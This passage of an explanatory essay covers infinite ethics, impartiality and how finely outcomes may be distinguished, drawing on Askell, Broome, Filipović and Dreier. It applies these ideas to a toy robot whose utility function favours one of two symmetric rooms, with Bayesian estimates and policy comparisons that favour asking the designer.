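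1. **Neither E nor O is better.** If we exchange the welfare of each person at an even place with that of the next person to the right, E becomes O and O becomes E. If E were better than O, Permutation Invariance would also make O better than E. The same argument rules out the reverse.
2. **E and O aren't equally good.** E is better than F by Strong Pareto, because people at places such as 2 and 6 are better off and nobody is worse off. If O were as good as E, O would also be better than F. But we can pair each odd place with a multiple of 4 and exchange their welfare, which turns O into F and F into O. F would then also be better than O.

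The two worlds are therefore incomparable. Goodman and Lederman attribute this result to Amanda Askell, whose *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) shows that such incomparability is widespread, even between worlds that contain entirely different people. She derives it from four axioms: a Pareto principle, transitivity, the claim that a comparison between two worlds also holds between exact qualitative duplicates of them, and the claim that we can permute the populations of a pair of worlds without changing the pair's qualitative properties. She considers giving up each axiom and finds every option highly undesirable. But accepting the incomparability creates puzzles about which acts are permissible, for both consequentialists and non-consequentialists.

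Goodman and Lederman ask how many comparisons an impartial ranking can make. If welfare can only be 0 or 1, the most decisive ranking ranks world w at least as high as world v exactly when finitely many people are better off in v and at least as many are better off in w. No ranking that satisfies both principles can compare any pair that this one leaves unranked. If there are more welfare levels, but only finitely many in each world, the most decisive ranking adds up each person's difference in welfare between the two worlds, and compares the worlds only if the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This requires a further axiom, that mixing two worlds with the same third world in the same proportions preserves their ranking. Goodman and Lederman also show that the result fails if a single world can contain infinitely many welfare levels.

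This ranking puts the shifted world above the original because the differences add up to 1. But it can't compare a world where 90% of people are well off with one where only the other 10% are.

We can compare more worlds if we put people in a fixed order. The "catching up" criterion adds up welfare along that order and ranks one world above another if its running total is never behind the other's from some point on. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is ranked above (0, 1, 0, 1, …) because its running total is always either level or ahead by 1. But if we swap each odd-numbered person's welfare with that of the next person, each world becomes the other and the ranking reverses, so the criterion violates Permutation Invariance. Moments in time may have a natural order, but as Askell points out, people don't, unless we think birth order matters morally.

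### An asymmetry that comes from a principle

A utility function gives each world a number, which makes any two worlds comparable. So if an agent's utility function over infinite populations satisfies Strong Pareto, it must violate Permutation Invariance. Goodman and Lederman also cite a stronger result by Basu and Mitra that, given a rich enough set of welfare levels, no real-valued function can both satisfy Strong Pareto and be indifferent to rearrangements that affect only finitely many people.

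In a constructed example, an asymmetric function avoids the problem by giving the person at place n a weight of 1/2^|n| and adding up everyone's weighted welfare. The original world is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the shifted world is worth 2.5, because the person at place −1 has a weight of 1/2. Every improvement raises the total, and every world has a finite value as long as welfare levels are bounded. Equal weights can't achieve this, because positive weights would give the original world an infinite value and zero weights would leave the total unchanged by improvements.

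*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi, which builds ethics on what is good for each individual. The paper argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. It concludes that, on this approach, value must be fundamentally agent-relative, so that different agents have different aims.

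This kind of asymmetry can follow from wanting improvements to count and wanting a single number for every world, so it needn't come from a meaningless label, a missing distinction or a mistake. But these principles don't determine whom to favour. If nothing distinguishes the person at place 0, centring the weights there is as arbitrary as valuing row 2. An agent could instead centre the weights on itself and give more weight to people nearby. It could state this goal without naming anyone, and agents in different places could follow the same rule while favouring different people.

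A designer can't defend the preference for room a in this way, because the robot's model has only three states. The defence is harder to dismiss for an agent whose model covers the whole universe. Askell argues that current cosmology gives us good reason to think the universe contains infinitely many people, and that many of the resulting problems would affect our decisions even if we thought an infinite population extremely unlikely.

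## Whether to refine the model or revise the goal

Anyone who repairs a utility function, by averaging or any other method, assumes that the utility function is at fault. Someone defending the robot's preference for room a can always reply that the model is at fault instead, and nothing in the utility function can prove them wrong.

### A refinement that always works

The defender only has to add the predicate "is room a" to the model, written as a row vector m = (0, 1, 0) that marks one state. An automorphism of the enlarged model must then satisfy mP = m as well as the old conditions. Swapping the rooms turns m into (0, 0, 1), so the swap is no longer an automorphism. Only the identity is left, so each room is an orbit by itself and every utility function is invariant.

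This works for any finite model and any utility function, because we can use u itself as the marker. The remaining automorphisms form the stabiliser of u, so u respects them all by definition.

Like the hidden quantity Q, the new predicate changes none of the robot's predictions, so no data can count against the refinement. A defender could get around a requirement that refinements change some prediction by saying that the rooms would look different through an instrument nobody has built yet. It is more useful to ask how probable such a difference is and whether anyone has a reason to care about it.

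### Maurice stays at home

Decision theorists have debated a very similar move in connection with transitivity, a basic requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked how finely we may distinguish outcomes when checking whether someone's preferences are transitive.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle, although he has a sensible reason for each.

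The usual defence splits "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

Unfortunately, anyone can use the same defence. In another of Filipović's examples, an investor, Herb, cares only about his returns, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and put one at the top of his ranking and the other at the bottom. If we allow this for any circle of preferences, transitivity no longer rules anything out. Likewise, if we can add "is room a" to the robot's model, the demand for invariance no longer rules anything out.

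Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a "justifier", and cowardice is a plausible one because it affects how good it is to stay at home. His second version lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but requires us to be indifferent between them unless there is a justifier.

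According to Filipović, Broome treats these as essentially the same condition, but they are not quite the same for a world model. If nothing justifies a preference between the side rooms, we would merge them into one state under the first version, but keep both and give them equal utility under the second. The second version is the better rule here because merging the rooms would prevent the robot from having the goal of visiting both.

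Both versions need a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and many decision theorists want to avoid making one. Broome attacked the view, which goes back to Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with one another. He argued that someone who holds this view can't limit how finely we distinguish outcomes, and so ends up allowing any pattern of choices.

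Filipović doubts that we can say in general what counts as a justifier. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down the real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse, and to know that, we first have to know whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two ways of staying at home as different. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of Fiat shouldn't. If it doesn't, Maurice has to ignore something that matters to him, for no clear benefit.

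This objection is weaker when a designer set the robot's utilities to represent her own wishes. We can ask her whether a difference between the rooms matters to her, so we don't need a general theory of what makes outcomes good. If there is nobody to ask, we still need such a theory.

### Choices that nobody can face

In 1996, Dreier proposed a way to test a distinction without a list of justifiers. If Maurice distinguishes two ways of staying at home, transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is an option, he thinks staying at home is cowardly. But he can imagine the choice, and if he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences are circular.

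We can ask the robot's designer the same kind of question. Suppose she says she values room a for its good light. We then ask whether she would prefer room a without the light or room b with it. If she still prefers room a, the light is at most part of her reason. This question is easier to answer than Maurice's because we can often make the exchange by moving the lamp. If she can't name any feature to exchange, her preference may depend only on the label.

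Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that Dreier's test can rely on the wrong comparison. His character Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more. She prefers home to Rome only because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains, so she fails the test designed for Maurice, although her preferences make as much sense as his. We would have to test every pairing to be fair to her. Similarly, a designer who fails the test for light may value room a because it is quiet.

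Filipović has the opposite complaint, that Herb can pass Dreier's test. Herb could have all the imaginary preferences it requires, and his choices would seem no more sensible. The robot's designer could also pass by wanting whichever room has the sign "a" on its door. That would be an odd thing to value, but a sign is a real object, and we can add it to the model.

### Describing the choice before judging it

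Mamou thinks Broome's problem lies outside decision theory. The theory starts from a description that supposedly includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that the list with one kind of "home" and the list with two are both complete in this sense. He is irrational if the first is complete but not if the second is. We would need a separate theory of representation to decide which list to use.

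He keeps the two theories apart partly because we could otherwise blame the description for every inconsistency and never find fault with anyone's reasoning. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* raises the same worry. If a decision model is supposed to capture everything that affects someone's preferences, then any model that makes the person look irrational must be a bad one.

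Filipović replies that this doesn't exclude Herb, who would include the pairings of shares in his description from the start. Still, the designer can catch slips by listing the features that matter to her before she enters any utilities. Any asymmetry that the list doesn't explain is then either a mistake or a sign that the list is incomplete. If she leaves out row 3 by accident, she won't already have written down a reason for it, but she may invent one if she makes the list afterwards.

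A richer description can also be justified. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version of the Allais paradox in which one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

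People tend to prefer L₂ to L₁ but L₃ to L₄. These preferences violate expected utility theory, because the two pairs differ only in the last column, where the options in each pair are the same. A common defence is that winning nothing is worse in L₁, since the person will regret giving up a certain $2,400.

This defence depends on a claim that could be false. For someone who values every dollar equally, L₃ is worth $9 more than L₄, and without regret L₁ would be worth $9 more than L₂. The chance of drawing ticket 1 is only 1%, so the regret has to be as bad as losing more than $900. We can check whether the person would give up a similar amount to avoid regret in other choices. Adding "is room a" to a model does not commit anyone to a claim of this kind.

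*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses a richer description to defend preferences in which the value of an outcome depends partly on what would have happened under a different decision. For example, a doctor might regard a patient's death as worse if the patient would have survived without the treatment. Critics have argued that such preferences can be intransitive or lead people into a series of trades that leaves them steadily worse off. The paper proves that the preferences satisfy the standard axioms if we define them on the outcomes of all the available decisions together, not just on what actually happens.

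The proof answers the charge of inconsistency, but a sufficiently detailed description would also answer it for Herb. The doctor has a better case because her distinction has a meaning that doesn't depend on her preference. Nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without treatment, but clinical trials can give some idea of how often a treatment kills people who would have lived without it.

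The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions to the threat that redescription makes expected utility theory empty. We can limit which descriptions are allowed, either by judging what people may reasonably distinguish or by weighing a description's fit with their preferences against its simplicity. Or we can accept that everyone's preferences fit the theory and use it only to organise and describe them. On the second approach, "is room a" is a good record of what the robot's utility function distinguishes. But someone who takes this approach will never find a typing mistake, because every mistake looks like another thing the designer cares about.

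Filipović prefers to leave the outcomes as they are and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. By analogy, a designer could require invariance for storage bays but not for people. The designer would still have to decide whether to require it for the side rooms, which depends on whether those rooms could differ in a way that matters.

### Preferring symmetric utility functions

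One reply to de Blanc's paper supports revising the goal instead. It proposes giving the agent preferences among utility functions, or meta-preferences, in the form of a prior probability for each function. When the agent changes its model, it adopts the most probable function that is compatible with its old utility function. If several new states translate to the same old state, their utilities must average to the old state's utility.

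The proposal is to favour utility functions that are smooth, simple and symmetric. A function is smooth if states that the agent can easily move between have similar utilities, and simple if a short, fast program can compute it. The preference for symmetry is the relevant one here, and it would strongly favour functions that are invariant under the world model's symmetries.

To see what smoothness does, suppose an agent thought it lived on a line of ten places, numbered 0 to 9, and valued place x at x. It then discovers that there are a hundred places, numbered 0 to 99, with ten for each old one. If it copies the old utilities, it gets a staircase, with 0 for the first ten places, 1 for the next ten and so on. Giving place y a utility of (y − 4.5)/10 produces a straight line with the same average over each group of ten.

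Symmetry would work similarly if the robot discovered that room a consists of two exchangeable alcoves. Utilities of 2 and 0 for the alcoves would average to the old value of 1, but the robot would assign 1 to each. But if the new model only replaces a and b with c and d, a one-to-one translation fixes both utilities, and the meta-preference has no effect. So the proposal prevents new asymmetries but keeps the existing preference for room a. To remove that preference, the meta-preference would have to override the recorded utilities.

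The main reason to revise the goal instead of refining the model is that wanting a difference to exist is no evidence that it does. A robot with a utility of 1 for room a would prefer that room whether or not it differed from room b. A robot that refined its model whenever its goal required it would be engaging in wishful thinking. The utility function could still be evidence of a difference, though, because whoever or whatever gave it to the robot may have known more about the rooms than the model includes.

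### When a preference is evidence

Bayes' rule tells us how much weight to give this possibility. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Before we look at the utilities, we give a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the rooms differ in a way that matters to the designer. If they do and she knows it, there is a 0.5 chance that she gives them different utilities. If they don't, there is a 0.02 chance that she does so by mistake. Once we see different utilities, the probability that the rooms differ is

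(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.05/0.068 ≈ 0.74.

The asymmetry can be quite strong evidence for a missing distinction. But the hypothesis has to be that the rooms differ in something like light or noise. If merely being room a counted as a difference, the hypothesis would have probability 1 from the start, and the utilities couldn't change that.

The result also depends on how likely the designer is to know about a difference if there is one. If she doesn't know, she can produce different utilities only by mistake, again with probability 0.02.

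| Chance that she would know of a difference | Probability that the rooms differ, given different utilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 1/2 | 0.59 |
| 1/5 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the source of the utility has no more information than the model contains, so the rooms are equally likely to get different utilities whether or not they differ, and the probability stays at 0.1. This row applies to a designer who has only the robot's matrices, or to a learning process that began with random values and never corrected them. The evidence may be much better if the utility comes from the agent's own past. For instance, the agent might have dropped the lamps from an earlier model to save memory.

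The other numbers matter just as much. If the software fills empty rows with 0 and designers often miss a row, the chance of a mistake might be 0.3 instead of 0.02. The probability that the rooms differ is then only 0.16, even if the designer would certainly know. If an inspector has measured both rooms and found them alike, a prior of 0.01 may be more sensible than 0.1. With that prior and a 0.02 chance of a mistake, the probability that the rooms differ is 0.20.

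Which room got the higher utility is also evidence. The designer gave it to the room that came first on the list. If nine slips in ten favour the first room, while a deliberate preference is equally likely to favour either, the probability that the preference was deliberate falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

A second form with the rooms in random order is much more informative. Suppose a designer who means room a chooses it again with probability 0.95, and one who chose it by a slip does so with probability 0.01. If she chooses room a again, the probability that the rooms differ rises from 0.74 to over 0.99. This assumes that slips are independent, but a designer who misread the floor plan once may well misread it again.

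### What to do while undecided

Sometimes the robot has to act before anyone can settle the question. As long as its belief is symmetric, it can use either the original utilities or their group average, since both lead to the same choices. We should still keep the original utilities, with a note of where they came from, even if the robot doesn't act on them. If we overwrite (0, 1, 0) with (0, 1/2, 1/2), we lose the record of which room had the 1. If we then learn from the designer's notes that a was the room with the good light, we won't be able to tell from the robot's utilities that a was the room she valued.

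The policies lead to different results once the robot can tell the rooms apart. Suppose it gets a camera that can read the signs on the doors, "1" and "2", but nobody has recorded which sign is on room a. It can also go to a charging station worth 0.7. We assume that the designer meant exactly one room with probability 0.74, the figure from above, with each room equally likely, and that otherwise she meant both.

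We can judge the policies by their value to the designer. We can't use the robot's present utility function, because replacing it is never an improvement by that standard. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article makes a similar point about choosing how to describe a decision, though in that case it isn't clear which utility function we should maximise.

- **Keep the original.** The robot translates its utilities once, using whichever of the two tied translations its search finds first. It then goes to that room and stays there.
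- **Average.** Each room is worth 1/2, so the robot goes to the charging station.
- **Hold both translations.** The robot treats the translation as an unknown fact and also allows for the possibility that the designer meant both rooms. Each room is worth 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 0.63, so for now it goes to the charging station too.

| Policy | Expected value per step before the designer explains | Expected value per step afterwards |
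|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hold both translations | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first two robots gain nothing from the designer's explanation, because their utilities are already fixed. A robot that kept the original utility but changed its translation after the explanation would be following the third policy. The third robot has a reason to ask. If asking meant standing idle for three steps, it would give up 2.1 at the charging station and then gain 0.3 a step, so it would break even after seven more steps.

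The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general result of this kind, which Good proved in 1967. Someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision. Without the charging station, the explanation would be worth 0.37 a step to the third robot. If the designer certainly meant only one room, the explanation would be worth 1/2 a step, the most possible with two rooms. In that case, an explanation with only an 80% chance of being right would be worth 0.3 a step.

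Holding both translations therefore does at least as well as the alternatives here, but the robot must choose its weights carefully. Suppose the new model lists two alcoves behind door 2 as separate states. If the robot gives equal weight to every state that could be room a, door 2 gets a weight of 2/3 just because the model describes it in more detail. The weights should depend on what the designer probably meant, so without further evidence each door should still get 1/2.

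The weights are useful only while someone might still explain which room the designer meant. If she has gone and no notes survive, the third robot will never learn this, so we can permanently replace its utilities with the weighted values and lose nothing.

It is better to resolve these ties while the designer is still available. De Blanc expects that in practice an agent would consider many possible models, and that its utility function would be translated to all of them before anyone turned the agent on. Any tie between translations would then come up when the designer could still resolve it. He also suggests giving utilities for only some states and letting the agent generalise to the rest. If the designer had left room b blank in her table instead of entering 0, an agent that preferred invariant utilities would have filled in 1, which is what she wanted if she had forgotten the row.

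The table below lists the three explanations with the findings that favour each and the response that it calls for.

| Explanation | Findings that favour it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The utility depends on a label that stands for nothing | The source can't describe the valued state without naming it, and a model without the difference predicts equally well | Use the group average, unless the source can describe what the label was meant to express |
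| The model lacks a distinction | The preference follows the same room when we shuffle the list, and the source names a feature or the data favour a model with two kinds of room | Refine the model, and find a record that links the label to the feature before choosing a translation |
| The source specified the utility wrongly | The preference disappears or follows the row when we shuffle the list, or the source rejects the original utilities when shown an alternative | Enter the utilities that the source intended, and average only if nobody can find out what they were |
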